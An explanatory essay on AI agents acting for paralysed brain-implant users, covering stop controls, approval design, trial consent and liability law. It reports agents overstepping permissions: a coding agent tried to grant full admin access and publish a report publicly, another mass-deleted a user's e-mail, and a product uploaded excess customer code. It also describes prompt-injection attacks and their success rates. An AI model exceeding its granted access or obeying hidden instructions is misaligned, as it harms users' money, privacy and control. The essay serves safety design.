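Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI launched in August 2026, runs in the cloud, so a caregiver could not stop it by unplugging the user's computer. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) describes it as returning when it has finished or needs approval, and SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* confirms that closing the app or the laptop does not stop the work. Nobody has disclosed whether Schock's prototype used Grok Bot, but it is the closest product for which SpaceXAI has published detailed controls.

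SpaceXAI's *Message and collaborate* tells users to send "Stop now" to end work immediately, and warns that this does not undo completed actions. It says a direct message takes priority over background work, but not whether software outside the model enforces the stop. Users can also take control of the cloud computer's screen, but they need a working cursor to do so.

A user can cut off the agent's access, but doing so takes several steps. Grok Bot's logins for connected apps are stored on a separate server and the agent never receives them, so revoking one should block that app even if the agent carries on. Websites require a separate step because the cloud browser stays signed in until somebody signs out. A person with an implant would need one control that does all of this at once.

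The agent's access to the e-mail account could also expire automatically, as a backup in case an immediate stop fails. If access lasted 60 seconds and the user's device had to keep renewing it, the agent would lose access within a minute of the last renewal.

### Misread instructions and hostile ones

An agent can still go wrong in several ways after the decoder has got every word right. It can lose an instruction, or assume permission it doesn't have. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked the company's coding agent for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish a report on a public site. An automated check blocked both actions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken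 routine instructions as permission for much more.

Sometimes the overreach comes from the product around the model. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI promised to delete the data, but customers whose code contained passwords might still have to change them because they had already been exposed. An approval screen would have helped only if it showed what data was leaving the computer.

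Prompt injection is different because someone causes it deliberately. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. If Schock asked an agent to summarise his e-mail, one message might contain a hidden instruction to forward his password resets to a stranger. His command would be harmless and correctly decoded, and he might never see the hidden text.

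The developers' published rates vary enormously:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 33% | AgentDojo, a public benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% | 72 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automated review | 5.83% | Same |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, automated review | 0% | Same |

The first figure comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, and the others from Anthropic. The Grok result can't be compared with the others because the attacks were different and the model is older. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, gives results for users who try to talk the model out of its rules, but no prompt-injection rate. The problem may have persisted, since Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes an attack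 that still extracted users' chats and personal information from Grok in August, although researchers had told the company about it in June.

Anthropic commissioned the tests in the other three rows from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, and has an obvious interest in the comparison. The tests left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. Zero successes in 720 attempts would normally put the true rate below about 0.4%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for wake phrases. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If all ten always came out the same way, there would be only 72 independent tests, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

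OpenAI found the same weakness in its own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded when they came directly through chat, but succeeded more often through tools and outside content.

Even a low success rate per attack creates a substantial risk for someone who is attacked often. If each hostile message independently had a 5.83% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 45%. Bradford Smith invited strangers on X to ask him anything, and an agent that read the replies for him would take in whatever they wrote.

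### What Grok Bot asks before it acts

SpaceXAI's main safeguard is Auto Review, which automatically checks each action the bot is about to take. According to SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, last updated in November 2026, most actions then run without asking the user. When an action needs approval, the user sees a card with the proposed action and its details, and can usually allow it once, always allow it, or deny it. Users can also write rules in plain words, such as "Ask first before sending any external email". A rule to ask first overrides a rule to allow.

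These rules address the weakness in Yue's safeguard. The condition Yue set existed only in the conversation, whereas Grok Bot stores its rules in the user's account. *Work with Grok Bot*, a guide from Cursor, whose accounts the bot uses, recommends backing safety boundaries with approvals and rules "rather than memory alone". A relative could type the rules once, so a paralysed user would need to make almost no effort.

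Auto Review guards against prompt injection by not treating text from an e-mail or web page as a request from the user. This is the right principle, but SpaceXAI has not published how often the check fails. The company describes Auto Review as model-based and advises users not to rely on it alone.

Some details suit a BCI user well, probably by accident. A card from a chat request waits indefinitely, so a slow answer does no harm. A card from background work expires after 30 minutes, and the action is not taken. Sending a new message closes any open card, so a false activation of the speech decoder would cancel a pending action rather than approve it.

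Other details suit him less well. Many cards that offer "Allow once" also offer "Always allow", so a slip of the cursor could save a permanent rule. By default the user must approve drafts of outgoing messages, but he can turn this off. If he saves a payment card with the bot, it fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time. SpaceXAI advises anyone who wants to approve every payment not to save the card, but someone who cannot type a card number would have good reason to save it.

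### Approving without looking

Anthropic's data suggest that asking the user to approve every action, the obvious response to all these errors, works badly even for people with a keyboard. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command.

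Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six that the check had allowed, so using both would have blocked only 89.6%.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify asking its customers fewer questions. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

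Users also choose to be asked fewer questions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users gave it more freedom but did not intervene much more often.

For a BCI user, each question costs more, and a simple model shows how this interacts with fatigue. Write *p* for the probability that an action is wrong, *q* for the probability that the user notices when asked, *H* for the time he would lose if the action went ahead, and *c* for the time it takes him to answer. Asking is worthwhile when

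*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

Suppose one action in a hundred is wrong and an answer takes four seconds, roughly what reading a short command and looking at a button might take Harrell. If the user notices 80% of errors, asking pays off for any mistake that would cost him more than about eight minutes. If he notices only 5%, the mistake has to cost more than two hours. A user who needs 15 seconds to answer reaches the half-hour mark even when he is alert. (The model counts only time, so it understates the cost of a humiliating message or an empty bank account.)

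Unnecessary questions therefore do damage beyond the seconds they take. They lower *q*, and the important questions become less useful too.

Someone who speaks through a decoder should still approve the agent's actions, even though Anthropic's result might suggest relying on the automated check alone. The check compares an action with the words the system received. If Schock says "Dan" and the decoder writes "Stan", a message to Stan matches the request, and only Schock can know it is wrong. The testers were judging technical commands in an unfamiliar project, whereas he would be judging whether this was the friend he meant.

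The kind of question matters as well. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some may have wanted a different approach, but they were evidently reading the plans. One plan at the start and a few questions at important steps would probably get more attention than a question at every step.

### Approval by consequence

The remaining problem is choosing which steps need approval. SpaceXAI itself advises requiring it for sending, publishing, purchasing, deletion and changes to live systems. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* goes further and describes an agent that by default asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service. This rule is easy to understand, but it also covers calendar entries and document edits that the user could reverse later, and a BCI user would need effort to answer each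 question.

A better arrangement for him would sort actions by how much harm they can do and whether he can undo it:

| Action | What the user does | If he does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, reading, opening ordinary pages | Nothing | The agent continues |
| Writing drafts, labelling, moving a few messages to the trash | Nothing, but he can undo each step from a list | The agent continues |
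| Sending messages, paying, deleting permanently or in bulk, changing permissions | Approves the exact recipient, amount or number of items | The agent does not act |
| Sending passwords to an unknown address, disabling the stop channel | Cannot approve it through the agent | The software blocks it |

The last row follows a category that Anthropic calls hard denies. Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so the user has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command himself. This protects a user who might approve the action because he is tired, or whose decoder might misread "no" as "go".

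Yue's case shows why approval rules have to consider the number of items affected. Moving one message to the trash is reversible, so a system that judged each deletion separately would have let the agent delete thousands. The messages can be restored only if the user notices within 30 days, and someone with a slow cursor could need hours to do it. A limit of 20 deletions per approval, for example, would have stopped the agent early without Yue having to send a message.

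Even reading a web page can leak information, because if the agent puts private text into the address, opening it sends that text to whoever runs the site. The software should therefore require approval before the agent opens an address it built from the user's data, as it would for a message.

It is easier to decide which row an action belongs to when the agent uses a direct connection to an e-mail service, because "send" is then a separate command that simple software can hold until the user approves. When the agent operates a website, sending a message and opening a menu are both clicks, so a model has to judge what each click will do. Anthropic's check missed 11% of dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. A BCI user's agent should therefore send messages and make payments through direct connections where they exist. Elsewhere, it should stop at the final page and leave the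 last click to the user.

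## Consent to an agent inside an implant trial, and the case of Rita Leggett

A trial participant who approves a payment on the final page consents to that one action, but he has already agreed to much more, including brain surgery, a research study, and software that the sponsor may later add or withdraw. He agreed to the surgery before he could know how much he would come to depend on the device. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, depended heavily on her implant by the time she had to give it up.

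### An implant that warned of seizures

Doctors diagnosed Leggett with severe chronic epilepsy when she was three. Her seizures were violent and unpredictable, and the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* quotes the ethicist Frederic Gilbert as saying she barely left the house. In 2010 she joined the first human trial of a device made by NeuroVista.

Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a unit below her collarbone sent the data to a handheld display. Software trained on each patient's own recordings looked for patterns that tend to come before a seizure. downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes the first alert, when Leggett was at the hairdresser and the display showed a white light and then a red one. She expected about 15 minutes' warning, which was enough to get home to bed. The alerts also gave her time to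 take clonazepam, a drug that can prevent seizures. Her seizures fell from three a month to none, according to AusDoc's *What happens when medical device companies 'abandon' patients with experimental brain implants?*

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the trial's 15 participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). One of them, Patient 6, is probably Leggett. She said the device was "like an alien at first", but later "it became me". It let her bake and shower safely, and she felt she could do anything.

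NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending about $70 million and failing to find new investors. Leggett kept the implant as long as her doctors could allow, but there would have been no company to help her if the battery had failed or the site had become infected. The Miami Herald's headline says she was "forced" to have it removed. She wanted to keep the device, but seems to have gone along with the operation because nobody could offer her a safe way to keep it.

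In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) drew on interviews with one participant over six years. They report lasting trauma after her implant was removed and write that the removal "robbed" her of abilities she had gained from it. This is one person's account, and losing an effective warning of seizures would distress almost anyone, so it is hard to tell from the interviews whether she was distressed at losing part of herself or at losing a very good treatment.

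Other participants reacted differently to the same device. Patient 4 ignored the warnings. Patient 3, whose display was "always beeping and always red", felt she had no control and became depressed, as she had been before the trial. An agent that constantly asks for approval might affect some users similarly, and a consent form could not show in advance which ones.

### Consent before dependence

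Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, think that in a case like Leggett's, her agreement to the implant and its eventual removal can be valid when she signed, but her agreement to the removal can lack the same authority after she had lived with the device for years. They reason that she could not have known beforehand what it would be like to rely on the device.

Serious illness and childbirth also change people in ways they can't foresee, but Zhao and Lin argue that an implant differs because it may become part of how a person acts. They draw on Cassinadri and Ienca, two ethicists who argue that a seizure-warning implant had become part of its user's mind because she was permanently connected to it, trusted it and depended on it. Even if this theory is wrong, someone who stands to lose the ability to go out alone should be consulted again.

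Leggett had agreed to the removal in advance, but Zhao and Lin argue that medicine generally doesn't hold competent adults to earlier directives after they have changed their minds. Their argument is persuasive about the operation, but it doesn't oblige anyone to maintain the device afterwards. A right to refuse the operation would have left Leggett with an implant that nobody supported, so she also needed money and a maintainer, which the trial could have arranged before it began.

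Zhao and Lin also want to separate leaving a study from having the implant removed, so that a participant could leave and keep the device with proper support. They note that the Chinese province of Hubei has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI. They suggest that this may encourage hospitals to remove implants if there is no matching arrangement for keeping them.

### Losing an agent

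Taking Grok out of Schock's system would not require surgery. He would keep the implant and the speech decoder, and another company's agent could probably do much of the same work, so he would lose far less than Leggett did.

But he could lose the agent much more easily than Leggett lost her implant. Removing the implant required surgery and her cooperation, whereas a company can switch off an agent remotely overnight. SpaceXAI could discontinue the product or close his account even if Neuralink was doing well. It could also replace the model, and the agent might handle the same request differently.

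People can also come to depend on software outside the skull. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* points out that, on the theory Cassinadri and Ienca use, objects outside the brain can also form part of the mind. In practice, a user who has organised his work around an agent may have to give up some of that work if he goes back to the cursor.

Before he starts, Neuralink should therefore tell him how much notice he would get before the agent was withdrawn, and whether he could move his rules and contacts to another one. He should also occasionally do important tasks without the agent, to make sure he still can.

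### Five separate agreements

A participant like Schock faces at least five decisions, and agreeing to one doesn't settle the others.

| Agreement | What he accepts | How he can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | The risks of implanting the device | Before the operation; afterwards, removal means more surgery |
| Study | Tests, recordings and follow-up | He can leave at any time, but the study keeps data it has already collected |
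| New software | An added function and its risks | He turns it off and keeps the rest |
| Each task | One result and the ordinary steps towards it | He refuses it, stops it or undoes what he can |
| Data sent to SpaceXAI | Commands and screen contents leaving the study | He stops further transfers; deletion depends on the company |

The first row complicates the freedom to withdraw. *The ethics of explantation* observes that removing an implant ends one treatment but is also a treatment itself. A patient is entitled to end a treatment, but doctors should not perform a harmful operation. Turning off an agent creates no such conflict, so a participant should be able to do it without giving a reason or leaving the trial.

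Agreement to a task should cover only what the user could reasonably expect. If Schock asks for YouTube, he accepts that the agent will open a browser and close a cookie notice, but he has not agreed to a paid subscription. He has not agreed to anything the agent does after a false activation, whatever he signed when he joined the study.

### Information, understanding and free choice

Valid consent requires enough information, an understanding of it, the mental capacity to decide, a free choice, and the freedom to withdraw later. US law turns much of this into specific duties. The main rules for medical device studies are in Title 21, Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*).

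Investigators must explain the study's purpose, duration and procedures, the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits and any alternatives. They must also cover confidentiality, treatment or compensation for injury, whom to contact, and the right to refuse or leave without penalty. Where appropriate, they must add other information, such as any extra costs, the consequences of withdrawing, and a statement that they will pass on significant new findings.

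For the Grok agent, the foreseeable risks would include false activations, wrong words, wrong recipients and hostile instructions hidden in web pages. The alternatives would include the cursor, an eye tracker, a different agent and a human helper. The investigator should also tell participants what nobody has measured, because a participant can reasonably accept an unknown error rate only if he knows it is unknown.

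The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Informed Consent* (2023) suggests checking a participant's understanding with methods such as a questionnaire. For consent to an agent, a rehearsal would work better. The team could have the agent pick the wrong contact in a dummy account and see whether the user notices and can stop it. This would also test the stop channel.

He should also learn that a mistake may not be his fault. Zhao and Lin cite interviews with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the device went wrong. One got cross with himself because he thought he hadn't concentrated properly. A participant who thinks this way might never report a fault in the agent.

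Free choice is harder to ensure. The engineers who offered Schock the agent also worked on the software that lets him speak. Nothing suggests they pressured him, but it can be awkward to refuse people one relies on for speech. The FDA recognises a similar problem when the investigator is also the participant's doctor, and advises making it clear that refusing won't affect the participant's care. Schock should likewise lose nothing by refusing Grok, so Neuralink should not reserve speech decoder improvements for people who accept the agent.

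Publicity can also distort the choice. The FDA treats advertising for participants as the start of the consent process, and sponsors may not claim that an experimental device is safe or effective for the purpose under study. News stories fall outside that rule, but prospective participants read them. 凤凰网 called the October demonstration a step towards "mechanical ascension". Whoever runs the next consent discussion may have to lower expectations to tasks such as opening YouTube.

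The regulations also ban wording that makes a participant waive, or appear to waive, legal rights, or that releases the sponsor from liability for negligence. The FDA gives "I waive any possibility of compensation" as an example of a forbidden phrase. The ban applies to consent to the research, so if a participant also had to accept ordinary consumer terms to use Grok, those terms might limit his rights in ways the consent form could not. The study's ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board (IRB), should therefore read both documents.

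### When new software needs approval

US rules allow some changes to happen as quickly as those that Neuralink's engineers made at Schock's home. eCFR's *Supplemental applications*, which is section 812.35 of the same title, provides three main routes:

1. *Approval first.* This is the default for a change to the plan of a device study. The sponsor needs the FDA's approval, and the IRB's where appropriate.
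2. *Notice within five working days.* The sponsor can make a change to the device first if it responds to information from the study and doesn't significantly alter the design or the basic principles of operation. Some changes to the study's procedures also qualify, provided they don't affect participants' rights, safety or welfare, the soundness of the study, or the balance of risk and benefit.
3. *The annual report.* This is enough for minor changes to things like monitoring or consent materials, under similar conditions.

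The sponsor decides first which route applies. FDA's *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) recommends starting with a risk analysis. If the analysis finds a new type of risk, the sponsor needs approval before making the change. Otherwise, the sponsor still needs credible evidence, such as test results, that the change isn't significant.

By this test, a better list of word suggestions would probably need only a notice. An agent with access to e-mail seems to add a new type of risk, because it can take steps that the user never individually chose. Neuralink could argue that opening YouTube under supervision added no such risk, or that its approved plan already covered controlling other software. The guidance is of limited help here because its examples are mostly physical, such as a thinner catheter shaft or a new adhesive.

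It is also unclear how much of the agent counts as part of the experimental device. A participant who opens a chatbot with his cursor is using ordinary software, as he would with a mouse. But Neuralink built the wake phrase and the link to Grok, so at least those parts probably belong to the device under study, while Grok itself may or may not.

The public registration doesn't settle the matter. Veeva's *VOICE*, a February 2026 copy of the NCT07224256 entry, lists two devices, the N1 Implant and the R1 Robot that inserts it, and gives the aim as providing an ability to communicate. FindATrial's *Robotic implantation of a precise brain‑computer interface to restore communication*, a June copy, describes six planned participants at one site in Dallas. Neither lists an agent as a treatment under study, but both predate the demonstration, and a registry entry only summarises the protocol.

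How the protocol treats the agent is therefore not public. Neuralink may have obtained approval, sent a notice, or decided that it needed neither. The FDA normally keeps such filings confidential, so the lack of a public record is not evidence that the company broke a rule.

### Capacity in ALS

Someone who can't speak or write may be fully able to decide whether to join a trial. The FDA's guidance allows such a person to enrol without a representative if he is competent and can signal his consent, unless state or local law requires one. People who can move only their eyes, such as the Stanford participant T17, can answer questions, so *Neurorights in the Constitution* is too sweeping when it describes locked-in patients with ALS as unable to communicate and therefore unable to consent.

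However, ALS can affect thinking as well as movement. Estimates vary with the test and the stage of the disease, but studies usually find that between a third and a half of people with ALS have some cognitive or behavioural change. About 10 to 15% have frontotemporal dementia, which can damage judgement, language and self-control. Among six people with ALS chosen at random, the chance of at least one having this dementia would be roughly 47 to 62%. The chance may be lower in VOICE, because it also admits people with other conditions and probably selects healthier candidates, but a sponsor should plan for the possibility.

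Most of these changes are mild and leave a person able to make his own decisions. Capacity also depends on the decision. Someone might understand what it means to let an agent play music but struggle to understand the risks of giving it his bank login. Apathy, a common behavioural change in ALS, could make him approve whatever appears on the screen, and weaker self-control could lead him to buy things he would once have avoided.

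The technology may hide signs of impaired capacity, because a doctor who judges capacity from text that a language model helped write could be assessing the software instead of the user. It would be better to turn off drafting and automatic completion during the assessment, and to use a test designed for people with limited movement, such as the Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen.

For progressive disorders, the FDA suggests reassessing capacity during a study. If a decline is expected, it recommends considering at the outset whether the participant should name someone to make decisions for him later. An assessment by a qualified person from outside Neuralink would be more credible than one by the company, which has an interest in keeping participants in a very small trial.

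### Saying yes through the device under study

VOICE participants should be able to consent to the surgery without using the implant, because ClinicalTrialsFinder's *VOICE* lists the ability to communicate in English among the entry criteria. But if ALS later takes away a participant's other means of communication and Neuralink then offers him new software, he would have to accept or refuse it through the device whose reliability is in question. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* describes consent to treatment through decoded speech as a legal problem that still needs work.

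While the participant can still use his eyes or a small movement, the investigator should confirm his answer that way. If only the implant is left, it helps to ask the question in opposite forms. If the decoder got a yes-or-no answer wrong 3% of the time, a person who wanted to refuse would appear to agree about once in 33 times. If the investigator asked both "Do you want the agent?" and "Do you want to go without it?", the decoder would have to get both answers wrong for him to appear to agree consistently. That would happen about once in 1,100 times if the errors were independent.

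The pair of questions also catches a fault that repeating one question would miss. A decoder stuck on "yes" produces "yes" to both, and the contradiction shows that something is wrong. The pair doesn't show that he understood the question, so he also needs to explain the choice in his own words. The investigator could then ask again on another day, preferably having him answer with the cursor instead of the speech decoder.

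The FDA recommends that the record describe the specific means by which a person who can't speak or write communicated agreement, and how the investigator answered the person's questions. For an implant user, that description should include the decoder version and whether a language model helped produce the words.

Zhao and Lin recommend renewing consent periodically. The FDA's regulations don't define renewed consent, but its guidance expects the IRB to decide whether new information makes it necessary. For an agent, the best triggers for renewal are probably changes to the user's risks, such as access to payments, a new company receiving his data, or the loss of his last way to stop the agent without the implant. A review at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, would catch slower changes in his health or dependence.

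Renewing consent for every update would be a mistake, because a participant who had to sign for each minor release of Grok would soon stop reading the forms.

### The spouse or caregiver

VOICE also requires a stable caregiver, so someone will usually be available to help. This caregiver could take three roles, and confusing those roles could weaken the user's consent.

His wife might help by holding up a screen or reading a form aloud. She may understand him better than anyone, but she may also finish his sentences, and he may not have the energy to correct her. The investigator should therefore ask him the important questions directly and wait for his own answer.

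As a witness, his wife would confirm that the discussion took place. US rules require a witness when the investigator presents the information orally and uses a short consent form. In its advice on participants who don't understand English, the FDA recommends a witness unrelated to the participant, if possible. The same precaution makes sense here, because a wife exhausted by caring for him may badly want the agent to work.

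She could decide for him only if he could no longer decide for himself and state or local law authorised her to act. Even then, she could consent to research on his behalf but would usually need separate legal authority to manage his bank account. An agent that still had the permissions he gave it could keep spending his money after he lost the capacity to supervise it. Those permissions should lapse until someone with the right authority reviews them.

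### Neural data and screen data

Consent to the study's recordings doesn't imply consent to send them to SpaceXAI. The information sent could include the brain signals, the decoded text, and any screen content the agent processes.

The brain signals may contain more than the command, since the Stanford experiments detected words that participants had only heard or silently counted. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* argues that the human right to privacy covers both neural data and what others can infer from it. Grok needs only the text of the command, so there is no obvious reason for the raw signals to leave the study.

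Screen data may be the greater risk in practice. An agent that operates a computer often works from images of the screen, which could show medical letters, bank balances or messages from people who have never heard of the trial. Schock's consent to share his own messages doesn't really cover his wife. Limiting the agent to one window would protect both of them better than a longer consent form.

Under the FDA's rules, data collected before a participant withdraws must stay in the study's database, because removing it could make the results misleading. That reason doesn't apply to copies that SpaceXAI holds to run or improve Grok. The consent form should explain this difference and state what data each company keeps and for how long.

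There is little research on what happens to the data after a device is removed. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, found no study that specifically addressed the legal questions about data. The Record reports that Buckwalter, who has Caltech electrodes in five areas of his brain, is working on this issue with other paralysed implant users.

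### Protection and paternalism

All these checks could leave a paralysed person with less freedom than anyone else. 凤凰网 reports that Schock often says ALS is terrible but his life isn't, and he may have little patience for people who want to limit how he uses his own computer for his protection.

Paralysed people already delegate everyday tasks. A paid assistant may open their post, type their messages and use their bank card, and no ethics committee approves each task, even though assistants sometimes do them badly. People who can use their hands can give an agent control of their e-mail without proving that they understand the risks. Summer Yue, an expert in the field, did so with poor results. Disability advocates use the term "dignity of risk" for the idea that removing every chance of a mistake diminishes a person's life.

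Privacy strengthens the argument. An agent may let someone write to a friend, look for a lawyer or buy his wife a present without another person seeing. If his wife had to approve everything the agent sent, he would lose that new freedom.

The comparison with human helpers is limited. A human helper can notice that the user looks puzzled and ask what he meant, and usually works slowly enough for him to object. An agent gives him less time to object, and decoding errors and prompt injection add risks that don't arise with a human helper. These are reasons to doubt the system no matter how good his judgement is.

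Many safeguards also give him more control. An able-bodied user can close the laptop, so giving a paralysed user an equally reliable way to stop the agent removes a disadvantage. The same goes for showing him the decoded command, letting him undo actions, and providing a log he can read. Developers should have to offer these safeguards, though he needn't use all of them.

Spending limits, blocked websites and caregiver approval take options away, so he should normally decide whether to have them. He might want a second person to approve payments above $500 but nobody to see his messages. Neuralink can still restrict what the agent does during a trial because the software is untested, and the IRB can require it to. But the restrictions should be based on evidence about the agent, not on a general belief that disabled people need supervision, and should loosen as that evidence improves.

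He should be able to lift a limit he has set for himself. Zhao and Lin cite the bioethicists Hurst and Bobier, who argue against using advance commitments to override a competent BCI user's later wishes. But if any decoded command could lift the limit at once, a decoding error could lift it too. Requiring a one-day delay and a second confirmation, with his eyes or a switch if he can use one, would let him change his mind without the risk that a single misread word would lift the limit. A command to tighten a limit or stop the agent should take effect immediately.

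## Who is accountable when the agent errs

Spending limits and approval steps will not prevent every mistake, and somebody has to bear the loss when an agent wastes the user's money. The best-known ruling on a conversational AI's mistake, in a dispute over an air fare, went against the company that deployed the AI.

### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights in both directions at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but did not pay.

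Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

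Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and $812.02 in all with interest and fees. (By the decision's own figures for fares and taxes, the damages should have been $670.88. Rivers added up two totals wrongly, each time by $10 and each time at Moffatt's expense.)

Other judges need not follow the decision. Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court ruling. In a message to fellow lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and "rather superficially analyzed". Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, which never produced the contract terms it relied on. An airline that produced its terms might have a better chance of defending a similar claim.

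The case also offers limited guidance on an agent like Schock's, because Air Canada's chatbot belonged to the seller, whereas Grok would be acting for the buyer. If a company is responsible for the software it uses, the same reasoning suggests that Schock is responsible for Grok. The decision would help him mainly if Grok misinformed him. If it told him that a non-refundable ticket was refundable, for example, its maker would be in a position similar to Air Canada's.

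### One ticket or two

Suppose Schock wants to go to a concert and thinks, "Hey Neuralink, buy a refundable ticket for Saturday." The refundable ticket costs $120. A minute later he owns two non-refundable tickets at $90 each. If he is too ill to go, he has lost $180, and if he goes, he still has a $90 ticket he never wanted. (With a flight, US rules would often give him 24 hours to cancel, which would solve most of the problem.)

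This could have happened in at least four ways:

- *A misread word.* The decoder wrote "buy a couple of tickets for Saturday". Grok bought two, and reasonably chose the cheaper kind.
- *An agent error.* The decoded text was right, but Grok overlooked "refundable". The payment page was slow, so it tried again and paid twice.
- *A hostile web page.* Hidden text on a page told any visiting agent to buy two of the cheap tickets.
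- *A careless approval.* Grok showed "2 tickets, non-refundable, $180" and Schock approved it without reading properly.

The seller sees the same thing in every case, an order for two tickets with a valid card and Schock's name on it.

### Contracts that software makes

In the United States, the starting point is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Grok seems to fit UETA's definition of an "electronic agent", which is a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step.

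Under section 14, as it appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The drafters explain in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under section 9, an electronic order belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters include the acts of the person's electronic agent, which they describe as a tool. Under these rules, Schock has probably bought two tickets.

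TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word* describes an early memorandum to the act's drafters that proposed treating an agent's operations as its user's acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". These defences might have helped Schock with everything except the careless approval. The finished act has no such list, although he could still try to prove fraud or another ground for undoing the contract.

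Under Section 10, an individual can escape an automated transaction if he made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent and that agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. He must promptly tell the other side about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning what he received, and not have benefited from it. The rule suits a shopper who types 1000 instead of 100 on a website, but it is a poor fit for someone using his own agent.

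The main difficulty is that the rule covers only errors by the individual. The drafters' comments treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error" and leave it to the ordinary law of mistake, so the rule probably does not cover Grok's double payment or the hostile page. The misread word is harder to classify. In one of the comments' examples, a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000. The drafters call this a "change" rather than an error, and the individual's right to escape covers only errors. A decoder that turns "a refundable ticket" into "a couple of tickets" looks much more like that computer system than like a typing slip by the user.

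A careless approval is at least Schock's own error, but he made it while dealing with Grok, and the rule covers errors made while dealing with the seller's software. The seller's website also probably displayed a confirmation page before payment, which normally defeats the right to back out of the purchase. Grok would have clicked through that page without Schock seeing it, and it is unclear whether a court would say he had an opportunity to correct the error.

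Some lawyers read the rule more generously. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* both interpret it as letting users reverse their own agent's purchases in some circumstances. The official comments weigh against this reading, but they are not law. The wording also varies by state. Nevada's version, in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error*, omits the words "by the individual", so it may cover an error by the user's agent. Schock's chances could therefore depend on which state's law applies.

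If section 10 does not help, he has to rely on the law of mistake. A one-sided mistake usually undoes a contract only if it is important, the mistaken party did not carry the risk of it, and at least one of three other conditions is met: enforcement would be grossly unfair, the other side caused the mistake, or the other side had reason to know about it. An order for two concert tickets would not make a seller suspect a mistake. An order for two seats on the same flight in the same passenger's name might, and an order for two hundred concert tickets certainly should.

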